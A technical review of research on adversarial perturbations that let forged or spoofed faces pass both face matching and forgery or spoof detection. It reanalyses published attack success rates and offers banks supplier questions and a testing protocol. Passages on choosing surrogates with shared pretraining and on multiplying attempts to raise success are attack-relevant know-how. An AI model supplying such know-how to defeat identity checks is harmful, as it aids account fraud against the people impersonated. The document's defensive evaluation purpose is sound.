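It is unclear what the last column measures. Chen and colleagues write that they calculated the match rate only on frames that had fooled the detector. SignFlip fooled it with 40 frames at the smaller budget, but no whole number of matches out of 40 gives the 21% in that column. Eight matches would give 20%, and nine would give 22.5%.

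The figures make sense if the column is a joint pass rate, meaning the share of all 100 forgeries that passed both checks. On that reading, 38 passed both services at the smaller budget and 27 at the larger. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and a misprint could also explain the odd value. Either way, fewer of the main attack's forgeries passed both checks at the larger budget. If the paper's description is taken literally, the number falls from about 25 (38% of 66 frames) to about 20 (27% of 75).

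Doubling the budget got nine more forgeries past the detector but, on the likelier reading, eleven fewer past both checks. SignFlip's successes against the detector rose from 40 to 74 frames, while the number that passed both checks rose only from 21 to 24. Measuring detector evasion alone would make SignFlip look nearly twice as dangerous as before and almost as effective as the newer method.

A larger budget can't make joint evasion harder in principle. Every image permitted at 0.062 is also permitted at 0.125, so the 38 successful images from the first test were still available in the second. But the search did not favor images that matched, and at the larger budget it produced changes that damaged the face more. A search that also tried to keep the match should achieve at least 38% at the larger budget, so the reported 27% is a poor estimate of the worst case.

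With only 100 frames, the 95% intervals are roughly 29% to 48% for the first joint rate and 19% to 36% for the second, so chance could account for some of the drop. Chen and colleagues also report no results for the untouched frames on either service. The detector may have missed some forgeries before they were altered, and the matcher may already have rejected many of the faces. The fall from 73% in the laboratory to 38% here therefore doesn't show how much protection a commercial system adds, especially since the matcher, the threshold and the frames all changed at once.

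A brief search in December 2026 found no study repeating this experiment on forgery detectors from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Work on deceiving matchers has continued. For example, *DiffAttack* (2026) steers an image generator to produce a face that misleads the matcher, instead of adding a pattern to a finished photograph. Generated faces might carry traces that a forgery detector could find, so they would be useful for testing both checks together.

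### Spoofs that have to gain a match

*Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* starts from spoofs that fail both checks. It has two versions, a 2024 preprint and a 2025 paper for IJCAI, an AI conference. They present different attack methods but test them in much the same way.

Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of images from Oulu-NPU, a collection of genuine and spoofed faces filmed on phones. Each pair had a spoof image of one person and a live photograph of another. The altered spoof had to look live and match the second person, with no pixel value changing by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale (an ε of about 0.04). The team computed each perturbation using one matcher and an anti-spoofing model called IADG, then tested it on three other matchers and a second anti-spoofing model, AMEL.

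The preprint first compares eight existing attacks that aim only at the matcher. The most successful of these matched the second person in 83.8% of cases on one unseen matcher. None of the eight passed both checks in more than 3.6% of cases, because the anti-spoofing models rejected at least 94% of the images. The attack with the 83.8% match rate had a joint rate of about 2%, while the one with 3.6% was the weakest of the eight on that matcher, so better impersonation did not raise the joint rate. Some of the joint passes may have been spoofs that the anti-spoofing model would have missed anyway, since the comparison includes no unaltered spoofs.

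Next, the team built up their own method one step at a time. The simplest joint version adds the two objectives together, so that the search optimizes for a match and a live verdict simultaneously. The share of images that passed IADG, the known anti-spoofing model, rose from 5.3% to 95.9%. At this budget, passing IADG as well barely changed the average success rate on the three unseen matchers, which went from 23.1% to 23.0%, although few of the images had matched to begin with. Only 20.0% passed AMEL, the unseen anti-spoofing model.

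The reported joint rates, meaning the share of images that passed both checks, are harder to interpret. For the simple sum, the preprint gives 40.9% with the known anti-spoofing model and 9.2% with the unseen one. For the full method, it gives 56.2% and 37.2%. But the full method's images passed the three unseen matchers in only 41.3% to 44.7% of cases, so the joint rate on those matchers cannot be as high as 56.2%.

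The preprint doesn't explain how the team combined the results for several matchers. The conference paper gives a separate joint rate for each matcher, which makes it possible to work this out. For one of the older attacks, the joint rate with IADG was 1.5% on each of the three unseen matchers, and 5.2% of the attack's images passed IADG. The average of 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 5.2 is 2.4, the figure in the preprint.

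The fourth number is for the matcher that the attacker used to compute the perturbation. If the attack always fools that matcher, the joint rate equals the pass rate at the anti-spoofing model. The same calculation reproduces the preprint's figure for all eight older attacks with both anti-spoofing models. This is still an inference, but another rule is unlikely because all sixteen figures match.

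A bank's matcher is one the attacker hasn't seen, so the easy fourth case should come out of the average. The corrected figures are much lower:

| What the attack aimed at | Anti-spoofing model | Joint rate in the preprint | Joint rate on unseen matchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher only | Known | 2.2% | 1% |
| Matcher only | Unseen | 1.4% | 1% |
| Both, objectives simply added | Known | 40.9% | 23% |
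| Both, objectives simply added | Unseen | 9.2% | 6% |
| Both, full 2024 method | Known | 56.2% | 43% |
| Both, full 2024 method | Unseen | 37.2% | 29% |

With the known anti-spoofing model, the corrected joint rates are almost the same as the match rates of 23% and 43%, so the second check stopped hardly any of the images that had passed the first. The unseen model, which the attacker could not study, stopped about three quarters of the matching images from the simple sum and about a third of those from the full method.

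The method in the conference paper achieved joint rates of 53% to 59% with the known anti-spoofing model and 27% to 29% with the unseen one. The second range is lower than the preprint's 37.2% but not meaningfully different from the corrected 29%, given the uncertainty in a sample of 1,000 pairs. The newer method was better at impersonation, fooling the unseen matchers in 56% to 61% of cases, but this was roughly offset by its lower pass rate against AMEL, which was 41.0% compared with 60.6% for the older method.

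Both versions attribute much of their success to managing conflict between the two objectives during the search. In the preprint, the last step tries to make the gradients of the two models more alike, and it raised the corrected joint rate against unseen models from 15% to 29%. That step also averages over randomly transformed copies of the image, which can improve transfer by itself, so some of the gain may not come from reducing conflict. The conference version gives cleaner evidence because its last step only adjusts the weight of each objective so that neither dominates, and the joint rates still rose from about 14% to between 27% and 29%. A tester who only adds the two objectives with fixed weights could easily underestimate the risk by half.

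The results vary a lot with the set-up. When the attacker computed the perturbation on a different matcher, IR152, the 2024 method did better at impersonation but got only 18.0% of images past AMEL, and its corrected joint rate against unseen models was about 14%. On CASIA-MFSD, an older collection of spoofs, the same method reached about 52%. A single percentage from one dataset and one surrogate matcher is therefore weak evidence of how a given product would do.

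Some other findings from the two versions are worth having:

- Multiplying the separate pass rates gives too low an answer. In the conference paper, 61.3% of images fooled one unseen matcher and 41.0% passed AMEL, which would give 25% if the two were unrelated. The measured joint rate was 29.1%.
- Matchers that their developers had trained to resist perturbations did not do better. The 2025 method fooled them in 63% to 74% of cases, compared with 56% to 61% for ordinary ones.
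- Aiming at the anti-spoofing model made the altered images look cleaner on two standard measures of image quality. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the search removes the visible flaws that such a model looks for.

The unseen anti-spoofing model may also be more similar to the one used to create the attack than "unseen" suggests. Qianyu Zhou, the second author of both versions, is the first author of the papers that introduced IADG and AMEL. Models from the same researchers could share design features or training data, and a perturbation might transfer between them more easily than between two rival companies' products. If so, 27% to 29% overstates the risk to a defender. This doesn't affect the result for attacks on the matcher alone, which hardly ever passed.

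### A face that the software must still find

In tests by Singh and colleagues, the attacker had to impersonate someone using an eyeglass-frame patch that did not hide the face. The attacker had full access to both models and could use any colours in the pattern, so the figures describe a worst case.

An impersonation aimed at both components succeeded in every run for four of the five people and in two thirds of the runs for the fifth. The team ran each attack three times, so the attack on the fifth person probably failed once. The matcher accepted this person in every run, which suggests that the face-finding software caused the failure, although the paper's text describes all the faces as detectable. The probability of detection also varied far more for this person than for most of the others.

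Attacks aimed at only one component worked every time against that component but less than half the time against the whole system. Singh and colleagues also tested dodging, in which the software must still find a face but the matcher must fail to recognise it. This worked in every run for all five people, and it would not have set off an alarm designed to trigger when no face is visible.

### How far these results apply to forgery detection

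In the three experiments, attacks aimed at one model got past both at very different rates.

| Experiment | Second model | Passed both when aimed at one | Passed both when aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, laboratory | Forgery detector | About 73% | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues, commercial services | Forgery detector | Probably 38% and 27% | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | Anti-spoofing model | 0.5% to 1.5% | 53% to 59% known, 27% to 29% unseen |
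| Singh and colleagues | Face-finding software | Below 50% | 67% to 100%, depending on the person |

The starting image explains most of the spread. Chen and colleagues' forgeries usually matched before the attack, so an attacker who worked only on the detector usually passed face matching too. Zhou and colleagues' spoofs passed neither check, so an attacker who worked on one still had to beat the other. In Singh and colleagues' test, the software could find the face before the patch got in the way. The 1% figure describes an attacker who starts with a bad spoof and targets only one model. It is weak evidence for a vendor to cite that two checks stop nearly everything, because it has little bearing on a fraudster with a good face swap.

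Zhou and colleagues' work is still informative about face swaps, because a perturbation has to hide signs already in the image whether it targets an anti-spoofing model or a forgery detector. Their matching results don't carry over, since a swapped face already matches the person it imitates. The more relevant figures are therefore the pass rates for the anti-spoofing model alone, which were 94% to 97% when the attacker knew the model and 41% to 61% when they didn't, at least with the surrogate matcher from the main comparison.

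It is uncertain whether forgery detectors show a similar gap. Glare and paper texture are different evidence from a blending seam or a generator's frequency pattern, and a perturbation might hide them more or less well. Chen and colleagues' transfer test gave 60% and 81%, but it was between detectors of the same type. A test across different types of forgery detector, with the match checked on an unseen matcher, would be much closer to the situation of a criminal who doesn't know what systems a bank uses.

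An attacker might also inject a picture of their own real face, altered to match Ana. Detectors tend to classify noisy faces as fake, so the perturbation that helps this attacker pass face matching might make them fail forgery detection, a conflict that a face swapper wouldn't have. Neither experiment measures this conflict, because the second model already flagged Zhou and colleagues' spoofs, and Chen and colleagues' forgeries already matched.

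All three groups also worked with still images. Chen and colleagues took frames from forged videos and attacked each one separately, so their results do not show whether a sequence of altered frames would look consistent. Consistency matters against a detector that tracks changes between frames, such as Amada and colleagues'. A system that judges a single selfie frame cannot check for such changes, and the 2023 results are the closest evidence available for that kind of system.

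## Choosing two models that do not fail together

A bank can control how much its two models have in common, though not which image an attacker starts from. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 10% of altered images. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 1% of the images get past both models. If both models make their mistakes on the same images, 10% get past both, and the second model stops no additional images.

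That arithmetic fits an attacker whose image would normally fail both checks. It fits a good face swap less well, since the swap already matches and the attacker only has to fool the forgery detector. In that case, the bank is protected when the changes that fool the detector also spoil the match. A bank would like checks that rarely fail together and that also conflict in this way, but a design can provide one property without the other.

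Most of these models have two parts. The backbone, by far the larger part, turns pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the image. A small head then turns the features into an answer, such as an embedding or a fake score. Suppliers can combine the parts in three main ways.

| Design | What the matcher and forgery detector share | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
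| Separate models | No weights, though perhaps training data | Mistakes may overlap less, and the bank can replace either model alone | Two large networks to run |
| Shared backbone, trained for matching and then frozen | The early layers | Cheap, and matching accuracy stays the same | One surrogate could imitate much of both models |
| One multi-task model | A backbone trained on both jobs | Cheap, and possibly harder to attack | The two jobs need different features |

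### What sharing saves and what it costs

The main reason to share one model between face matching and forgery detection is that it takes less computation. Kunwar and Rattani (2025), in *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection*, built one model that matches faces and also detects spoofs and digital forgeries. Its backbone has 86.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its detection head has about 1.2 million, so a second backbone of the same size would be about 70 times as large as the head. That difference could determine whether detection can run at all on a cheap phone, but it matters much less on a bank's server.

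Sharing a backbone can also damage the matcher. Kunwar and Rattani first trained the backbone to match faces, then trained it further to detect attacks. Matching accuracy on genuine faces from FaceForensics++ fell from 99.43% to 95.03%, so the matcher made nearly nine times as many errors. On CelebDF, accuracy fell from 95.23% to 86.50%. The detector still did little better than chance, labelling 51.3% of FaceForensics++ images correctly in a test where half were fake.

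The remedy was to freeze the backbone after it had learned matching, so that matching accuracy could not change, and to attach the detection head partway through the backbone. The deepest layers supply the features that matching depends on, which stay the same when lighting or pose changes, but they mostly discard the fine texture that detection needs. Kunwar and Rattani tried attaching the head at each of 18 successive blocks in the backbone's third stage. At the sixth block, it reached 97.2% accuracy on digital forgeries and 86.8% on physical spoofs. At the eighteenth, it reached only 86.3% and 66.3%.

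These detection figures are somewhat inflated because Kunwar and Rattani chose the best block using the same test sets they used to report its accuracy. On a third test set, the head reached 79.1% accuracy, but three quarters of those images were spoofs, so labeling every image a spoof would have scored 75%. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of digital manipulation averaged 72.4%.

The damage to matching also came from training on the two tasks one after the other. A model that learns both together might keep more of its matching ability, although Kunwar and Rattani note that earlier models with two heads on the same final features often did poorly at both.

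None of their tests used adversarial perturbations, so the security effect of a frozen, shared backbone has to be inferred. An attacker who obtains the backbone has the matcher's main component and much of what the forgery detector computes. One surrogate can then stand in for both models, which helps every attacker. But a change to the features that the detector reads also affects the matcher and might spoil the match. This hinders a face swapper but could help a dodger, who wants the match to fail.

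### What similar features imply

Separate models can still compute similar features. Chen and colleagues ran 256 frames from FaceForensics++ through face matchers and forgery detectors, averaged the features from intermediate layers, and compared the results by cosine similarity. For the same faces, the two kinds of model produced highly similar features, both on clean frames and on frames with adversarial perturbations. They attribute this to both kinds of model capturing the general structure of a face.

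The measurement is weaker evidence than it sounds. In many networks the features are mostly zero or positive, so almost any two lists of them will have a high cosine similarity. Even (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), which are in opposite orders, score 0.71. Averaging over many frames also removes much of what distinguishes one face from another. Comparison with an unrelated network, such as one trained on photographs of buildings, would have given a baseline, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

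The attack needed fewer queries when it started from a perturbation computed on a matcher. Without that start, it still succeeded on every frame against ResNet50 and on 99.2% of frames against ViT-B.

The best starting perturbations came from the matcher's middle layers. The final layers, closest to the embedding, were less useful. This agrees with Kunwar and Rattani's finding that detection worked best from features partway through a matcher. Matchers and detectors seem to share a general description of the face, more than the identity itself.

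The similarity also doesn't show that one perturbation can serve both of the attacker's goals. Chen and colleagues computed the starting perturbation to push the matcher's features away from those of the forged face, which is closer to dodging a match than to keeping one. The rest of the search used only the forgery detector's decision. The finished images matched only slightly more often than those from older attacks that didn't use a matcher, so the matcher-based start doesn't explain why most of the finished images matched.

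### Separate models with a common origin

Developers usually build a forgery detector by adapting a backbone that has already been trained on another task with a large dataset. This earlier training is called pretraining, and two unconnected suppliers may have used the same data for it.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured how much this matters in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, which as of September 2026 was the most systematic test of the question for forgery detectors. They built 60 detectors from every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training forgeries. Half the detectors were pretrained on face recognition, so they began as face matchers, and the other half were pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The training forgeries were face swaps, reenactments, fully generated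 faces, edited faces, or all four together.

The researchers then used two attacks to compute perturbations of up to about 0.03 for 2,000 forged images on each detector in turn. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of methods, and CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that still works after small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. The researchers tested every altered image on the other 59 detectors and counted the forgeries that each detector had caught before but now accepted as genuine.

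With CW-EOT, 33% of attacks transferred between detectors pretrained on face recognition, and 27% between detectors pretrained on ImageNet. When the pretraining differed, 6% or 12% transferred, depending on the direction. With AutoAttack, 12% transferred when the pretraining matched and 2% or 3% when it differed.

Simple averages like these can be misleading, because detectors that share one property may share others. So Mamede and colleagues also compared pairs that differed in only one respect. The table shows the percentage-point increase in successful transfer when the surrogate and the target share a property.

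| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same type of training forgeries | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same broad family of design | 3.7 | 7.1 |

No single property mattered most under both attacks. A supplier who tests only with AutoAttack could conclude that a different backbone solves most of the problem and that training data hardly matters. Testing with CW-EOT, which was the stronger attack on average, would suggest the opposite.

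Two models can share pretraining without sharing any weights. In 750 of the 870 comparisons behind the pretraining figures, the surrogate and target had different backbone designs, so neither could have contained a copy of the other's weights. They shared the pretraining data and task. A bank that asks only whether its suppliers use different architectures could therefore miss this important connection.

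#### One surrogate or many

AutoAttack and CW-EOT both succeeded more than 99% of the time when the attacker had full access to the target detector. With a single surrogate chosen without regard to the target, average success fell to 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. At those lower rates, the detectors look fairly safe against an attacker who doesn't know the model.

Mamede and colleagues then measured the share of forged images that at least one surrogate could get past the target. They excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or whose training included all of the target's forgery types. Even so, 64.5% of the forgeries got through on average. When they excluded only the target itself, the average was 96.4%.

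The number of attempts helps explain the jump from 19.5% to 64.5%. For each target, between 30 and 40 surrogates remained, and two attacks on each gave 60 to 80 versions of every image. Thirty independent attempts with a 3% chance each would produce at least one success about 60% of the time. Half of the remaining surrogates also shared the target's pretraining, so they were more similar to it than the exclusions suggest.

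The 64.5% figure also depends on the attacker knowing which version will work. A fraudster applying to a bank would have to submit the versions to find out. The risk from one blind attempt is closer to 7% to 20%, at least for detectors like these, but it rises towards 64.5% when a criminal group can spread many attempts over many accounts. A supplier who quotes the result for one surrogate has tested only the single blind attempt.

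The detectors were not very good. Their average AUC was 0.753 on a mixture of forgeries and 0.626 on CelebDF, and each came from a single training run. A stronger commercial detector might behave differently. Face-recognition pretraining didn't clearly improve accuracy. Detectors with that pretraining averaged 0.688 on the mixture, well below the ImageNet group's 0.817, but did slightly better on CelebDF, at 0.648 compared with 0.603. A developer who avoids face-recognition pretraining to keep the detector different from the matcher may therefore give up little accuracy.

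#### The missing test between matcher and detector

These results all concern transfer from one forgery detector to another. A bank needs to know whether the same altered face can fool both a face matcher and a forgery detector, but Mamede and colleagues did not compute perturbations on matchers or check whether the altered faces still matched anyone.

Even if a detector and a matcher share a weakness, the same change to an image may not fool both. If detectors that began as matchers share weaknesses with each other, they may share some with matchers too. But there is no particular reason to expect a perturbation that makes an attacker's face resemble Ana's to also lower the detector's fake score.

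The better-supported conclusion is that if a bank's forgery detector began as a well-known public matcher, an attacker who guesses this can choose a surrogate with the same pretraining and expect the attack to transfer better.

A direct test would take little work because the team has released 240,000 altered images, many of them face swaps or reenactments of identifiable people. Anyone with a face matcher could run those through it and count how many fool an unseen detector while still matching the right person. Testing perturbations computed on matchers would require a new experiment, ideally on the same 60 detectors, to compare the half that began with face recognition with the half that didn't.

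### Whether several tasks make one model harder to attack

Supporters of a multi-task model can argue that it is safer as well as more efficient. The main source for the safety claim is Mao and colleagues, whose formula implies that tasks with less in common are harder to make fail together.

They tested the idea on photographs of streets and indoor scenes. In one experiment, they trained 110 networks on two tasks each and then attacked only the main task. Under attack, 90 of them did better than a network trained on the main task alone, and the average improvement was about 10%. The effect depended heavily on the second task. Adding object labelling to a network that estimates depth improved its performance under attack by 59%, while adding a task about shading to a slightly different depth network made it 17% worse.

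In other experiments, the attacker targeted all the tasks at once, which is closer to joint evasion. Mao and colleagues report gains of up to 7 points in object labelling and up to 60% less error on other tasks. Some of the gains on street scenes were smaller. A network that only labelled objects scored 44.8 out of 100 on clean images and 15.8 under attack, while one that learned two further tasks scored 45.8 and 16.4. Learning all three tasks also reduced the error in estimating depth under attack by about 15%, but it was still about three times the error on clean images.

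Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) disputed the general claim that multi-task learning improves robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, they argue that adding tasks without choosing them carefully gives a false sense of robustness. Mao and colleagues' own results, which ranged from 17% worse to 59% better, support at least that part of the objection. The more favourable view is still common, though, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the positive effects of multi-task learning on robustness as quite well explored.

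That paper also pairs a model that finds objects in a picture with one that outlines them, and treats disagreement between the two as a possible sign of an attack. This doesn't carry over directly to identity checks, because a matcher should accept a face swap and a forgery detector should call it fake, so those two results don't conflict.

The dispute over multi-task learning leaves two gaps for a bank. Mao and colleagues' attacker wants to make the answers wrong in any way possible, whereas a face swapper wants to change one answer and preserve the other. Mao and colleagues also compare multi-task models with a single-task network, but a bank needs to know how one multi-task model compares with two separate models when the same image has to pass both checks. Until someone runs that comparison, cost is a better reason than robustness to buy a multi-task model.

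### Components that complement each other and still share weaknesses

A system built for another purpose shows more clearly how components fail together. *DOCTOR TRIGGER* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for publishers to check whether a face circulating online is still the version they released. Before publication, the publisher adds a faint signal to the image and stores a private record of its frequency pattern. The system can later compare a circulating copy with that record.

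Three of its scores are relevant. The first measures how far the copy departs from the record. The second comes from a learned record model that combines 75 measurements from the same comparison. The third comes from an image-only detector, which looks for signs of forgery without using the record. Lee and colleagues attacked these scores on 200 pairs of genuine and face-swapped images, with full knowledge of the score under attack. They then measured how well each score still separated genuine images from face-swapped ones.

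| Target of the attack | AUC of direct comparison with the record | AUC of learned record model | AUC of image-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Image-only detector | 0.964 | 0.926 | 0.000 |
| Direct comparison | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.994 |
| Direct comparison and image-only detector | 0.124 | 0.797 | 0.000 |

An AUC of zero means the score ranked every pair the wrong way round. The attack made swaps look less suspicious and genuine images look more suspicious, so the figures exaggerate what a fraudster could do by altering forgeries alone.

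The image-only detector and the direct comparison complemented each other well because an attack on either one barely affected the other. The learned record model was a poor backup for the direct comparison. It collapsed under an attack aimed only at that comparison, because the two use related measurements. A forgery detector that takes a matcher's embeddings as input may be similarly vulnerable to attacks on the matcher.

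Complementary scores still didn't stop an attacker who targeted both models. In the last row, the direct comparison and the image-only detector fail on the same images. Targeting both did have a drawback for the attacker, since the learned record model performed far better than when the direct comparison was the only target. Presumably, the attack had to divide its limited budget between two goals, so less of its effect carried over to the learned record model.

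Lee and colleagues also found that all three scores became less reliable after an image generator partly redrew the images, even though the generator had no access to the private record. At the strongest setting on whole face crops, the AUC fell to 0.67 for the direct comparison, 0.73 for the learned record model and 0.84 for the image-only detector. Using models with different designs helps less when an attack removes evidence that all of them need.

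A backup detector can also work on one dataset and fail on another. In another attack, the researchers copied part of a genuine image's frequency pattern into a face swap. On FaceForensics++, this reduced the share of swaps caught by the direct comparison from 99.5% to 6%. The image-only detector still caught 99.5%, but it also flagged 14% of genuine images. On CelebDF, the same detector caught 14.5% of the altered swaps, and the two tests together caught 26.5%. The detector had been trained on FaceForensics++, so it worked best on familiar material.

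The setting differs from a bank's because a publisher has the exact image it released, while a bank has only an earlier photograph of the same person. The figures therefore can't predict how often a fraudster would pass an identity check. They do show that a supplier's three components can provide fewer than three independent sources of evidence.

### What to ask a supplier

Where computing resources allow, separate models with different pretraining and different training data are the safer default. The evidence for this is indirect, so a buyer should ask how separate the models are. Even models from two different companies may have started from the same public checkpoint, a published file of trained weights.

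- What did each backbone learn before its present job, and from which datasets? The name of the architecture isn't enough, since Mamede and colleagues found that common pretraining helped attacks transfer even between different designs.
- Does the forgery detector use any of the matcher's layers or embeddings? If it does, the supplier should say which ones, whether it froze them, and how accurate the matcher was before and after the detector was added.
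- Which forgeries did the detector learn from? A detector trained only on public collections is easier to imitate. Private examples should help, but they are a weak reason for confidence on their own, because many attacks in Mamede and colleagues' test still worked without the target's full training set.
- Do both models receive the same crop at the same resolution? Different preparation means that a perturbation has to survive two sets of changes. Small differences may not help much, though. CW-EOT allows for slight shifts and changes of scale, and it transferred better than AutoAttack.
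- How many surrogates did the supplier use to test for transfer, and did any share the product's pretraining? Buyers should ask for the average result and for the share of images that at least one surrogate got through.
- Who checks these answers again after an update? A supplier that replaces its detector's backbone with the one in the matcher can remove much of the separation without changing anything that the bank sees.

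Some suppliers will refuse to answer because, they say, secrecy makes attacks harder. They are partly right, since unfamiliar models resisted attacks built on a single surrogate much better than known models did. But Mamede and colleagues conclude that hiding the model and its training data does not show that a detector is robust. A bank can ask for the details under a confidentiality agreement.

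## Measuring the combined system

Answers to those questions help a bank predict whether its two models will fail together, but a test can measure how often they do. The tester sends the same altered faces to both models and counts how many get past both. The test must also include honest applicants, because a system that rejects everyone would get a perfect score on altered faces alone.

### A test in five steps

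1. Describe the attacker. State which face the attack starts from, whether the attacker wants to gain, keep or lose a match, which models they can inspect, what replies they see, how many tries they get, and how large the perturbation budget is. Each combination needs its own result, since an average over easy and hard attacks describes no real attacker.
2. Fix both thresholds on honest people. Pairs of different people set the matcher's threshold, say at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and genuine selfies set the forgery detector's. A separate group of genuine users then shows how many people each check turns away. After that, nobody changes the thresholds.
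3. Send each attack image to every check. All the models should receive the same file, after the same compression and cropping as in the live service. Submit each forgery before and after the perturbation, or nobody can tell how many would have passed anyway.
4. Record every score and decision. Many systems stop at the first rejection, so the tester has to switch that off. Otherwise the log will lack the matcher's answer for every image that the detector caught. The log should also include attempts in which the software found no face.
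5. Report the pass rate for each check, the joint pass rate and the share of genuine users whom the whole system rejected, with the number of attempts behind each figure.

The second step can change a result several times over. The best evidence comes from voice systems, which also combine two models, one that checks who is speaking and one that checks whether the speech is genuine. In *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020), Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues took two of the best fake-speech detectors from a 2019 competition and gave each combined system a penalty score, where lower is better. When they chose the detector's threshold using the test recordings themselves, the better system scored 0.037. When they chose it beforehand, using development recordings, the same system scored 0.326, nearly nine times as high. The other system's score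 rose from 0.079 to 0.499.

On a second set of attacks, simulated replays of recorded speech, the choice only changed the best score from 0.0715 to 0.0718. Kinnunen and colleagues suggest the difference was small because one procedure simulated all the replays, which made the attacks in the development and test data alike. But a face altered to beat one particular product may be very unlike anything in the development data, so a result that depends on a threshold chosen in hindsight deserves little trust. AUC has a related weakness because it uses no threshold.

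### Why two pass rates don't give the joint rate

Suppose the tester submits 1,000 altered faces. The matcher accepts 600 of them (60%) and the forgery detector accepts 450 (45%). Those two figures leave the joint pass rate almost wide open:

| How the passes overlap | Pass both | Pass matcher only | Pass detector only | Pass neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 50 | 550 | 400 | 0 |
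| Independently | 270 | 330 | 180 | 220 |
| As much as possible | 450 | 150 | 0 | 400 |

The joint rate can't exceed 45%, because only 450 images passed the detector. It can't fall below 5% either, since 600 and 450 passes add up to 1,050 and there are only 1,000 images, so at least 50 must have passed twice. In general, if p and q are the two pass rates:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ joint pass rate ≤ min(p, q)

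Multiplying the rates gives 0.60 × 0.45 = 27%. This is correct only if the two results are independent, meaning that passing the matcher makes an image neither more nor less likely to pass the detector. There is no good reason to expect this of adversarial images. An attacker who searches for images that satisfy both models pushes the joint rate towards 45%. An attacker who hides the traces of forgery and ignores the match may push it towards 5%. The joint rate therefore depends on the attack as well as the two models, and it can't be calculated from the single rates, only measured by counting the images that pass both.

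Adding checks doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the service also runs an anti-spoofing model that accepts 90% of these injected faces. The joint rate could now be as low as zero, or it could still be 45%.

### What the checks cost honest applicants

The same reasoning applies to rejections of genuine users, though the range is much narrower. If the matcher rejects 2% of them and the forgery detector rejects 5%, the combined system rejects between 5% and 7%. It rejects 5% if everyone who fails the matcher also fails the detector, and 7% if nobody fails both. If the errors are independent, it rejects 1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%. Assuming independence introduces little error here because both rejection rates are small.

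For genuine users, the bank benefits when the two checks' errors overlap. If Ana's dark selfie fails both the matcher and the detector, the bank turns away one customer, but if hers fails only the matcher and her neighbour's fails only the detector, it turns away two.

An overall rejection rate can be low even when the rate for some groups is much higher. For face matching, NIST allows results for any demographic group to be at most 25% worse than for the whole population, so if the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, no group's rate may exceed 0.75%. Its rules on detecting forged media contain no such limit. A detector that too often mistakes one group's skin for generated texture could therefore make the combined system unfair to that group, even if the matcher meets the limit. This would show up only in the combined rejection rate for each group.

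Retries affect both how often attackers pass and how often genuine applicants are rejected. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing both checks, and the service allows three independent attempts, the attacker's chance rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But real attempts are seldom independent. Three versions of one forgery tend to fail for the same reason, as do three selfies that a genuine applicant takes with the same cheap phone. The report should give results per attempt and per applicant, under the live service's retry limit.

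### How many attempts are enough

The true joint pass rate can be above zero even if no attempt passes during testing. If the rate were 1%, 300 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who sees no passes in 300 attempts can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For at least a few dozen attempts, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

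| Independent attempts, no passes | Joint pass rate could still be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 3 of the 300 attempts had passed, the measured rate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2% to 2.9%.

The 1% limit holds only if the 300 attempts are independent. A laboratory might reach 300 by making ten versions of a forgery for each of 30 victims. If all ten versions for one victim tend to pass or fail together, the test provides little more information than 30 independent attempts, and the limit is nearer 9.5%. Adding victims usually improves the estimate more than adding versions.

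In October 2026, Burt (2026) reported in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that a product had blocked every attack in a laboratory's injection test. A buyer who sees a result like this should ask how many attempts, faces and kinds of attack the test included. The confidence limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, so testing any number of face swaps from one tool doesn't show how the product would perform against perturbed ones.

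### What APCER, BPCER and IAPAR measure

ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the current edition of the anti-spoofing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates. APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the anti-spoofing model classifies as genuine. BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. Both rates measure only the anti-spoofing model and not the matcher, so a mask with an APCER of 40% may never get anyone into an account if it doesn't look like the victim.

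Testers calculate APCER separately for each type of attack, where a type means fakes made in the same way from different people's faces. ISO explains why with an example of two systems tested against ten types. One stops every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other stops 85% of every type. The first system is less secure despite its better average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type gets in every time. For perturbed faces, a tester can treat each combination of attack method and budget as a type and report the most successful one first.

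The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures the whole system. It is the share of impostor attacks of one type that pass both the anti-spoofing check and the face comparison, which makes it a joint pass rate for physical attacks. Testers count final acceptances, so they don't have to assume that the checks fail independently. IAPAR doesn't show which check stopped an attack, which is a reason to keep each check's decision as well.

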